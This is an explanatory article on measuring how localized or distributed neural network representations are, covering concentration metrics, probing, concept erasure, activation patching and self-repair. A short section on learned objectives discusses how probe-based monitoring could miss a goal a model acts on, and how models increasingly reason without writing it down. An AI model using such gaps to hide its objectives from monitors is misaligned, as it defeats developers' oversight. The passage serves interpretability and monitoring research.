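# Measuring how localized or distributed a neural representation is

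## What it means for a representation to be localized or distributed

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple computing units. These numbers carry information about the input, such as that the subject of a sentence is plural or that a photograph contains a car. Researchers call the pattern that carries a piece of information a representation. A representation is localized if a small part of the network carries the information, and distributed if many parts carry it together.

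Two researchers can examine the same network on the same task, disagree about whether a representation is localized or distributed, and both be correct because they counted different parts.

### The parts of a network

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, converts each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. For every input, the network computes new intermediate numbers, called activations. The weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and they determine what each layer does with the activations it receives.

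Every layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a head might carry the information that "keys" is plural to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. The MLP block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number separately through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the list to its original length. The numbers after the nonlinear function and before the second matrix are the activations of the MLP's neurons. Debates about neurons in language models are usually about these neurons.

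The residual stream ties the layers together. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as a running sum:

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

Here rᵢ is the residual stream at one token after layer i, aᵢ is the output of that layer's attention block, and mᵢ is the output of its MLP block. The sum starts from the token's initial vector, and each block only adds to it. A later layer can therefore remove something only by adding its negative, and anything that later layers don't cancel stays in the stream through the last layer.

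At a single site in the network, such as one layer at one token position, the residual stream is a vector of several thousand numbers, or a point in a space with several thousand axes. Whoever describes the point chooses the axes, which are called the basis. In a toy site with only two neurons, the network might signal "plural" by setting both to 1 and "singular" by setting both to 0. In the neuron basis, which has one axis per neuron, both neurons carry the information. If the axes are rotated by 45 degrees so that one runs through the point (1, 1), the plural has coordinates (√2, 0) and that axis carries all the information, even though the network hasn't changed.

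A line such as the one through (1, 1) is a direction, meaning a fixed linear combination of neurons. Several directions span a subspace. In a real network, nobody knows the correct rotation in advance, so some methods learn it from data.

### Local and distributed codes

In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) gave the name "local representation" to a scheme that uses one unit for each thing, so that a network has a chimpanzee unit and an onion unit. In a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns of many things. Both conditions are necessary. A hundred units that all respond only to chimpanzees would still be a local code with redundant units, because none of them helps represent anything else.

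Part of the appeal of distributed representations was the way they help a network generalize. When a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the connections from the units active for "chimpanzee" change. Many of those units are also active for "gorilla", so the network becomes more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too, without a separate mechanism for generalizing.

Distributed representations can also need fewer units for a given accuracy. Suppose n units encode the position of a feature in a k-dimensional space, and accuracy is the number of positions they can distinguish along a line through that space. If each unit has its own small zone, with no overlap, accuracy grows only as the kth root of n. If each unit instead has a large zone of radius r that overlaps with many others, accuracy grows as n·rᵏ⁻¹, because a point moving along the line crosses many zone boundaries, and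 each crossing changes the set of active units. For a feature with six dimensions, doubling the radius multiplies accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Hinton and colleagues called this use of large, overlapping zones coarse coding. It works only when features are sparse, because when many are crowded into the space at once, the active units no longer identify which combination is present.

They did not think that any of this contradicted the evidence that different regions of the brain do different jobs. In their example, one module of the network represents whoever does the liking and another represents whatever they like. The pattern for "chimpanzee" spreads over the whole of its module, but each role has its own module. They called this "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". They also conceded that it is hard to draw a line between local and distributed representations. If a network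 has a unit for chimpanzees that partly activates the units for similar animals, thinking of a chimpanzee activates many units there too.

In the same year, Paul Smolensky made the related point that a network's high-level concepts need not correspond to individual neurons, and Arora and colleagues still cite him for it. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) take this to be typical of today's networks, with each concept spread across a set of neurons that overlaps with the sets for other concepts.

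### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

Early work on image networks found many neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explains them by proposing that a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, so it represents each feature as a direction in activation space, and these directions are not all perpendicular. "Feature" is a loose term for any property of the input that the network might represent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines superposition as the case in which a layer of dimension n linearly represents many more than n features, and classes it as a subtype of distributed representation.

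Features interfere with each other when a space holds more of them than it has dimensions, because their directions can't all be perpendicular. In a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles. If three features are placed 120 degrees apart, a reading along any one direction also picks up minus one half of the value along each of the others. In spaces with thousands of dimensions, even randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so the interference stays small if only a few features are active at a time, much as with coarse coding.

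Superposition builds on the linear representation hypothesis, the broader claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong form, in which all features are represented this way, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has well-documented counterexamples. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and several arrange the numbers they add along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong form "almost certainly false" for transformers, but describes the evidence that many individual features are represented linearly as abundant. The weak form is easy to defend, perhaps too easy, because no single counterexample could refute it.

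A circular representation can still be localized, because a circle lies in a plane. The day of the week, for example, can be confined to two dimensions instead of one. Researchers writing in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread similarly argued that most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features, but would have to start over if features did not behave linearly at all.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If a representation and its rotated copy count as the same, the number of neurons involved cannot be a property of the representation, because rotation changes that number.

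Superposition is now in dispute. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its founding examples, and that ordinary architectural flaws and weak tools explain most of the mixed neurons in early image networks. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if one counts positive and negative activations separately, but notes that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

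Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually means changing many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. A network can therefore spread a fact over many neurons even if a person can understand each one individually, so the previous results are not quite evidence for localization.

### What has to be fixed before the question has an answer

How localized a representation appears depends on the unit being counted, which can be a neuron, a direction, an attention head, a whole layer or a weight. The choice can change the result by orders of magnitude. Arora and colleagues searched the open model Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that suffice for choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are". They set all other units to their average values and checked whether the model still preferred the right form. They needed about a hundred times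 as many units when they counted the coordinates of the MLP's output as when they counted its neurons, although only a single matrix multiplication separates the two. They suspect that neurons do better because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives training a reason to line features up with neurons but not with output coordinates. With a better method for ranking the units, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Whether 200 counts as few depends on the purpose, since it is a tiny share of the model but a lot to inspect by hand.

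The range of inputs matters as much. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, silenced the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they studied in another open model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. But they chose the weakest activations anew on every pass through the network. A neuron that is weakly active on a recipe may be strongly active on a court ruling, so the result doesn't show that 92 percent of the neurons could be deleted permanently. Researchers also use the same feature name for different kinds of input. Lee and colleagues point out that one study of "gender" tested whether "king" turns into "queen", while another used sentences about nurses. They conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. A claim about localization also needs all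 four to be stated.

Asking where a network represents a piece of information can mean asking where someone can read the information out, where the network uses it, or where a change would alter the network's behaviour. These places can differ, as they do for the price of soup in a chain café. Anyone can read the price off the chalkboard, the printed menu, yesterday's receipts or the till, but only the list inside the till determines what a customer pays. Erasing the chalkboard doesn't change the bill. If the manager wants customers to pay less, she can edit the till's list, but head office restores the old price every night. A standing discount on hot dishes would keep the bill lower, even though the discount rule doesn't contain the price of soup.

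To find out whether information is readable at a site in a network, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations there as its input. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it. The circuit that first illustrated superposition may be an example. It seemed to show an image network storing a car feature across a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons recovered it. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit in 2019, now reports that nothing downstream reads that combination.

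A failed probe can also mislead, because the information may be readable in terms the researchers haven't tried. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, but those for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 percent in the fourth of the model's seven layers.

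Testing whether the network uses the information requires altering the activations at a site and observing the output. Editing goes further and changes the network itself, usually its weights, to produce a different behaviour. A successful edit shows that changing that part of the network can change the behaviour, but researchers have wrongly taken this as evidence that the information is stored there.

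### Learned objectives

A learned objective is a goal that a trained network represents and uses to choose its outputs. It may differ from the goal its developers trained it on. If they reward a model whenever people rate its answers highly, the model may end up aiming for helpful answers or for high ratings, and the two look alike until an unhelpful answer would be rated higher. Decoding "the rater will like this" from the activations with a probe isn't enough to identify a learned objective, because the model could represent that information without using it to choose its outputs.

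Where a network represents such an objective matters to anyone who wants to monitor for it. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out, but this is becoming less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and argues that this makes it more urgent to inspect activations directly. A single well-placed probe might be enough if the objective is represented in one compact location. But if the network represents it in several forms, or in different places for different inputs, the probe could miss it while the model acts on it.

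Removal is harder still. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. This knowledge consisted of facts rather than goals, but a developer who deletes an objective and sees the unwanted behaviour stop would have the same reason to doubt that the objective is gone, and would need to know where else in the network to look.

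## Concentration metrics and the choice of basis

To measure how localized a representation is, researchers usually start by giving every unit a score, such as how active it is or how much the output degrades when it is removed. A concentration metric then reduces these scores to one number that reflects how few units account for most of the total. At least six such metrics are in use, and two of them can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders.

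### Six metrics on one example

The table below uses a layer of eight units in which one unit accounts for 70 percent of the total score, three account for 10 percent each, and the other four account for nothing. N is the number of units, and pᵢ is unit i's share of the total score. The threshold t is 0.01, and p₍ₖ₎ in the Gini formula is the kth smallest share. The last two columns show the effect of adding eight silent units to the layer and of replacing every unit with two copies that split its share.

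| Metric | Formula | Eight units | Silent units added | Every unit copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count above a threshold | number of units with pᵢ > t | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Treves–Rolls sparseness | 1 / (N Σpᵢ²) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Normalized entropy | −Σpᵢ log pᵢ / log N | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Gini index | 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (N − k + ½) / N | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
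| Hoyer sparsity | (√N − 1/√Σpᵢ²) / (√N − 1) | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.68 |

The participation ratio is the easiest to interpret because it is an effective number of units. If k units share the total equally, the ratio is k, so a ratio of 1.9 means that the layer is about as concentrated as one in which two units share the total equally. The Treves–Rolls measure, which comes from neuroscience, is the participation ratio divided by N. Normalized entropy ranges from 0, when one unit has the whole total, to 1, when all units have equal shares. Unlike the other three, the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, and Hoyer's measure are higher when the representation is more concentrated.

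The plain count depends heavily on the threshold t. Raising t from 0.01 to 0.2 cuts the count from four units to one. In a real network hardly any score is exactly zero, so setting t to zero would count nearly every unit.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) tested many such measures against formal criteria, several of which come from ideas about wealth. The "Robin Hood" criterion, for example, requires sparsity to fall when some activity is moved from a more active unit to a less active one. According to *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016), only the Gini index met all six criteria in that comparison. Two of the six correspond to the last columns of the table: adding silent units must raise sparsity, and copying every unit must leave it unchanged.

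It isn't obvious that a measure of localization should rise when dead neurons are added, or stay the same when every neuron is duplicated. Adding eight dead neurons raises the Gini index from 0.73 to 0.86, although it doesn't change where a behaviour comes from. Duplicating every neuron doubles the number of places to inspect, yet the Gini index stays the same. The participation ratio is the better guide to how many places to inspect.

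A larger model can be more concentrated than a smaller one by the share of neurons it needs, yet more distributed by the number. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in their prediction error to 2.9 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needs 37.9 percent of its neurons and the largest needs 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other three families of conventional models in the study show the same pattern, though less strongly.

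### Across units or across inputs

Neuroscientists apply the Treves–Rolls measure in two ways. They compare different units' responses to one input to measure population sparseness, or one unit's responses to different inputs to measure lifetime sparseness. A network can have either kind of sparseness without the other.

Suppose a researcher shows four sentences to a layer of four neurons. If neuron 1 fires equally on every sentence and the others never fire, each sentence has a population value of 0.25, the lowest possible with four neurons. Yet neuron 1 has a lifetime value of 1, because it doesn't distinguish between the sentences. Now suppose all four neurons fire on the first sentence and on nothing else. Each neuron is as selective as it can be, with a lifetime value of 0.25, but the first sentence activates the whole layer. The onion unit in a local code is sparse in both senses.

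Tigges and colleagues tested sparseness across units by silencing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations, selected afresh on every pass. A claim that each neuron has a single function concerns its behaviour across inputs, and the choice of inputs can make a neuron look selective. The model they studied is a mixture of experts, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many separate MLP blocks. inneratom-ai found that neurons in two other mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. Sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

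### What the scores measure

The formulas work on any list of positive numbers, so the meaning of the result depends on what the scores measure. Researchers have used activations, probe weights, and causal contributions as scores.

Activations measure how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron that sits at 10 on every input would account for most of the total activation in a small layer, although it carries no information about the input. Using each neuron's variance instead of its average activation solves that problem, but a neuron that varies a lot may still have no effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap describe an MLP neuron as adding a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. The neuron's effect therefore also depends on the length of that vector and on whether later layers respond to it, which cannot be determined from activations alone.

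Strong activations tend to matter more. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence when their activations are above their own 97th percentile or below their 3rd. They had to trace and remove activations to establish this, because an activation's size alone doesn't show its effect.

A probe can give weight to a neuron that carries no information about the probed feature on its own. Suppose neuron A has the activation s + n and neuron B has the activation n, where s is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and n is noise unrelated to s. A good probe subtracts B from A to cancel the noise and leave s. The two weights are then the same size, so their participation ratio is 2, even though B alone carries no information about whether the subject is plural. Probe weights also depend on the scale of the activations, since a neuron with small activations needs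 a large weight to have the same influence on the probe.

Causal contributions come closest to measuring how much a network uses each unit. Researchers remove or replace a unit's activation and record how the output changes. The simplest version removes one unit at a time, but when two neurons do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) instead used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They added units to the network in many random orders and scored each unit by the average improvement when it was added. With this method, two neurons that do the same job each get half the credit.

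From these values they compute an "index of distributed computation". They square each contribution, divide by the sum of the squares to get shares, and take the normalized entropy of those shares. They square so that negative contributions don't cancel positive ones, but squaring also exaggerates the largest contribution. In the eight-unit example, it raises the largest share from 0.7 to 0.94 and lowers the entropy from 0.45 to 0.14. Taking absolute values would have prevented the cancellation without this exaggeration. The index can't be compared with an entropy computed from unsquared contributions.

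Dixit and colleagues applied the index to small networks that classify handwritten digits. Training with a penalty on large weights concentrated the computation in a few neurons. In a network with 200 hidden neurons, removing the 40 most important left a penalized network guessing at random, while a network trained without the penalty still classified half the digits correctly. Removing the other 160 did not reduce the penalized networks' accuracy. These removals are better evidence of concentration than the index, which fell as the networks grew. Part of that fall may simply come from dividing by log N, which lowers the index whenever a larger network has more idle neurons, as in the table.

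In unpenalized networks with about 50 hidden neurons, just enough for the task, the average size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its contribution. The correlation was high in penalized networks, especially under the penalty that drives many weights to zero.

The same method scales to language models if the units are large. In Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts, removing the 70 that contributed least to arithmetic lowered accuracy on school maths problems by 14 percent, about as much as removing a single important expert. Even with experts as the units, the calculation took nearly nine days on one processor, so it is too slow to repeat for every neuron in the model.

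### Rotating the axes

Everything so far takes the units as given. A direction in activation space has a participation ratio too, if one takes a vector v of length 1 and treats its squared coordinates as shares:

PR(v) = 1 / Σvᵢ⁴

A direction along a single neuron's axis has a participation ratio of 1. If the axes rotate so that the same direction spreads evenly over four of the new axes, each of those coordinates is ½, each share is ¼, and the ratio is 4.

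A random unit vector v in d dimensions has a participation ratio of about d/3, below the maximum of d because its coordinates are uneven. The average of vᵢ⁴ is 3/(d(d + 2)), so the sum over all coordinates is about 3/(d + 2), and the participation ratio is roughly the inverse of that sum. With 4,096 axes, this gives nearly 1,400. A probe direction with a ratio of 1,300 is therefore about as spread out as a random direction, while one with a ratio of 50 would be far more concentrated than expected by chance.

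This null value assumes that all axes vary equally. If a few neurons vary much more than the rest, a direction computed from the activations may look concentrated for that reason alone. It is safer to compare its concentration with that of a direction computed the same way from shuffled labels, which have no real relationship to the activations.

Any direction has a participation ratio of 1 in a basis that uses it as an axis. A low ratio is therefore meaningful only if there is an independent reason to use that basis. For MLP neurons, the reason is that a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, and researchers call such a basis privileged. No comparable operation acts on the separate coordinates of the residual stream, so the number of coordinates a direction involves matters less there.

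The wrong axes can also make a simple representation look tangled. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a network whose features are all perpendicular to each other but don't line up with its neurons. Each neuron responds to several unrelated features, although there is no superposition and a rotation would separate the features completely. The natural measure in this case is the number of dimensions a concept needs, which doesn't change when the axes are rotated.

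### Sparse probing and leakage

A sparse probe is a classifier that may use only k neurons. Researchers train probes with one neuron, then two, four, eight and so on, to see where accuracy stops rising. If one neuron does as well as the whole layer, a very local readout exists. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe grows to hundreds of neurons, the information is spread out, at least in the neuron basis.

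Choosing the neurons is hard. A layer of 10,000 neurons contains more than 800 quadrillion sets of five, so researchers first rank the neurons, for example by how much their average activation differs between the two classes. This ranking would put neuron B from the earlier example near the bottom, because its average is the same for singular and plural subjects. The sparse probe would then leave out B, even though B makes A easier to read.

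Even if a one-neuron probe is perfectly accurate, other neurons may carry copies of the same information. To check, researchers have to remove the neuron and probe the rest. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, do this for subspaces, using three measures. Retention is the accuracy of a probe that sees only the subspace. Leakage is the accuracy of a probe that sees everything except the subspace. Interference is the error rate in decoding another concept after the subspace is erased, which shows whether the erasure also damaged that concept's representation.

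They tested the framework on BERT, an older language model, using short biographies labeled by gender and profession. Logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe, found a direction that predicted gender with 99.3 percent accuracy. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, found a different direction with the same accuracy. But after they erased the first direction, a new probe could still predict gender from the rest of the activations with 98.7 percent accuracy. After they erased the LEACE direction instead, accuracy was 58.6 percent, close to the 53.5 percent from always guessing the more common gender.

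The two-neuron example helps explain the difference. The probe's direction is A − B, and erasing it leaves A + B = s + 2n, which still carries a noisy trace of s. LEACE instead erases the direction in which the class means differ, which here is neuron A, and this leaves only n. Logistic regression finds a direction from which gender can be read well, and someone who reported only its retention could easily mistake that direction for the one in which BERT represents gender. Low leakage is better evidence, though it still measures what a linear probe can read and not what BERT uses.

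Erasing a larger subspace can also damage information about other concepts. LEACE's subspace for profession, which has to separate 28 classes, overlaps with gender. Erasing it raised the error in decoding gender from about 1 percent to 15 percent.

Naowarat and colleagues also compared speech sounds with speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model with 768 dimensions at each site. For 39 classes of sounds, LEACE's subspace had retention of 82.6 percent, against 87.8 percent for the whole space, but its leakage was 29.6 percent, well above the 7.8 percent from guessing. Speaker identity was harder to confine to a subspace. A 40-dimensional subspace was enough when they fitted it to the same 40 speakers they tested. It failed for new speakers even when they fitted it to 1,172 others, with retention of 60.9 percent and leakage of 39.7 percent.

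With 500 dimensions erased, leakage for new speakers fell to 6.9 percent. With 700 it fell to 3.7 percent, but the error in recognizing speech sounds after the erasure rose from about 12 percent to 37 percent. Speaker identity therefore occupies a small subspace for a fixed group of people but most of the space for people in general. A concept that developers want to monitor could also occupy more dimensions than they identified, if they find its subspace with one set of examples and the model later processes different ones.

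### Neurons as units after 2026

For several years, most researchers would have said that counting neurons measured the wrong thing. In 2023, a paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic. The usual remedy was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. In late 2026, several groups argued that neurons had been usable units all along.

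Cammarata retrained the early image network that the famous examples came from, keeping its size and training data but modernizing its architecture. After retraining, at least 99 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of neurons have one function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Weak activations complicate the count. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether to count that as one function or two is subjective.

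Shone and Dunlap reached a similar view by looking at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a mixture of unrelated concepts, but in both cases it adds "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, which makes it more reasonable to count neurons from different layers together.

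A single neuron can control one step of a computation that involves hundreds of neurons, so finding such a neuron does not show that the computation is localized. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 50 questions such as what the capital of the state containing Dallas is. In most cases, changing the strength of a single neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But on the Dallas question alone, their method identified 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer.

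Chris Potts of Stanford University doubts the broader claim and thinks Cammarata's essay amounts to little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of how the best models work. His estimate doesn't contradict the finding about single neurons, since one can understand many parts of a system without knowing how the whole works.

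Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, raise a more technical objection by asking whether units can be told apart when several are active at once. If K units are active, their condition requires the overlap between any two to be below 1/(2K − 1), or about 0.5% for 100 active units. Neurons generally do badly on this test and learned features do better, although the features reconstruct the activations less accurately. Hu and colleagues use "neurons" to mean the coordinates of whatever representation they are studying, so the result doesn't carry over directly to the MLP neurons in the other studies. With a new type of sparse autoencoder, they obtained units that pass both the overlap and reconstruction tests, but basic human concepts were still usually spread over several units in different layers.

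The evidence makes it more reasonable to count MLP neurons, but the counts won't necessarily be small. They can even rise as a network grows and its neurons become more specific. Cammarata found that a small image network may have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car, so a researcher has to count more neurons for "car" in the larger network.

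## Interchange interventions on layers, heads and sets of components

Removing a neuron deletes all the information in its activation, so a drop in performance doesn't show which information mattered. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more selective because it changes only the information that differs between two inputs.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the procedure with the base input "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The source input is a similar prompt with a different answer, such as "The Louvre is in".

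1. Run the network on the source input and save its activations.
2. Run the network on the base input, but overwrite the activations at one site with the saved ones.
3. Let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the output with that of an ordinary base run.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the site carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks, and later layers use it. The source input determines what the experiment can find. With the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" as the source, the experiment would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text. Neither experiment would detect a component that does the same thing on the original and source inputs.

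To measure the change, researchers usually compare logits, the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference z and the total effect T are:

z = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome")

T = z(source input) − z(base input)

Suppose z is −5 on the Colosseum prompt and 5 on the Louvre prompt, so that T is 10. If patching one site raises z from −5 to 1, its effect is 6, or 60 percent of T.

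Logits suit this purpose because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logits depend almost linearly on the final sum. By contrast, a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on what the other components contribute. The logit difference can still mislead, because a patch that merely damages the network can lower the logit of "Rome" and so raise z without adding any information about Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking both logits separately.

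*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and the method of altering the input can each change which sites look important. It recommends swapping words in the input instead of the older practice of adding random noise, and gives tentative evidence that some alterations make the model behave abnormally.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

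Researchers often start from a clean prompt that produces the behaviour being studied and a corrupted prompt that doesn't. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether a site is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run, called noising, tests whether the site is necessary to maintain it.

Noising and denoising can disagree about the same component. Suppose component C responds only when A and B both carry the clean signal (an AND arrangement). Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one doesn't bring it back, so noising finds both components and denoising finds neither. If C instead responds when either A or B carries the signal (an OR arrangement), restoring one is enough and corrupting one does nothing, so only denoising finds them.

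Restoring a late site can also hide the contribution of earlier ones. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron converts the combination into the answer. Restoring the neuron's activation is enough to recover "Prize", because the saved activation already reflects the head's output. Restoring the head's output alone fails, because "Peace" is still corrupted.

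Deleting a component is a different test from patching it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) considers components whose activation affects the output with a weight β. The effect of a patch depends on β times the difference between the two inputs' activations, while the effect of a deletion depends on β times the activation on the base input. A component with an activation of 10 on both inputs can therefore have a large effect when deleted but none when patched.

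### Whole layers and single positions

If the two inputs have the same number of tokens, patching the residual stream at every token position of one layer always has an effect of exactly T. The later layers depend on the input only through these states, so when all of them come from the source run, the rest of the computation is the same as in the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove this in *Whose Effect Is It?* and use whole-state patching as a reference for learned patches. In the terms that Geiger and colleagues take from causal mediation analysis, the layer completely mediates the effect of the input.

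Patching a whole layer recovers 100 percent of T for every layer and every task, so full recovery is not evidence that a layer has a special role. Researchers can test localization only by patching part of a layer, such as one position or one head.

Patching a single position may not reproduce T, because later layers still use the base run's activations at the other positions. In an example from Tanyel and Ayvaz, two movie reviews differ in an adjective and a verb. In the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching only one of these words at layer 2 has roughly half the effect of patching the whole layer.

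The effect of a partial patch can also exceed T. In Pythia-410m, patching the adjective and verb positions together gave 120.3 percent of T at layer 14 and 121.7 percent at layer 15. This happened in only one of the seven models tested on this task, but it shows that a mixture of base and source states can move the answer further than the source input does. The percentages for separate positions therefore needn't add up to 100.

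### Copies and self-repair

When two components do the same job, removing them one at a time gives each a score of zero, even though removing both would destroy the behaviour.

A well-studied case in GPT-2 small, an early language model, comes close to this. The model reads "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that removing all three changes the logit difference between the two names by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

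McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they compared two measures of each layer's importance: how much the layer's output adds directly to the logit of the model's top answer, and how far that logit falls when the output is swapped for its value on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, because the swap also removes whatever later layers would have read from that layer.

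They traced the discrepancy to two changes in later layers. When they disabled attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. These changes were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Earlier researchers had suspected dropout as the cause because it might encourage a network to develop backups.

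Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same scores as an irrelevant component while the main components are intact. They therefore remove the main heads first and then look for heads whose importance has grown. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method separated the known backups in GPT-2 small from the other heads with a score of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that left the main heads in place. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave a score of only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general. The method only works if researchers already know the main components.

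Some apparent repair may not involve a backup. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of what the head adds. Removing the head takes away the 3 it added, but the neuron also stops subtracting 1, so the logit difference falls by only 2. The neuron appears to have repaired a third of the damage, but it applies the same rule with or without the head and holds no second copy of the answer.

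In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair generally comes from counterweights, which oppose the main signal less as it weakens, rather than from backups that switch on. Simply removing the signal can't distinguish the two, so they varied its strength in steps. In four language models judging whether statements were true, the contributions of 68 out of 81 later units changed linearly with the signal's strength, and 52 of those 68 units opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at strengths in between fairly well. The proportion of counterweights may not be typical, because they selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity.

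Their account is compatible with a backup that looks dormant. Suppose a unit contributes 1 − λ, where λ is the strength of the main signal. Its contribution is linear in λ, with no threshold at which it switches on, but it is 0 in the intact network, where λ is 1, and 1 when the signal is gone.

Compensation also happens in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer added when processing ordinary text. The size of the correction depends on the size of the previous layer's contribution, so weakening one layer would also weaken the correction. But GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, even though it has the best-known backup heads, so corrections between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of compensation.

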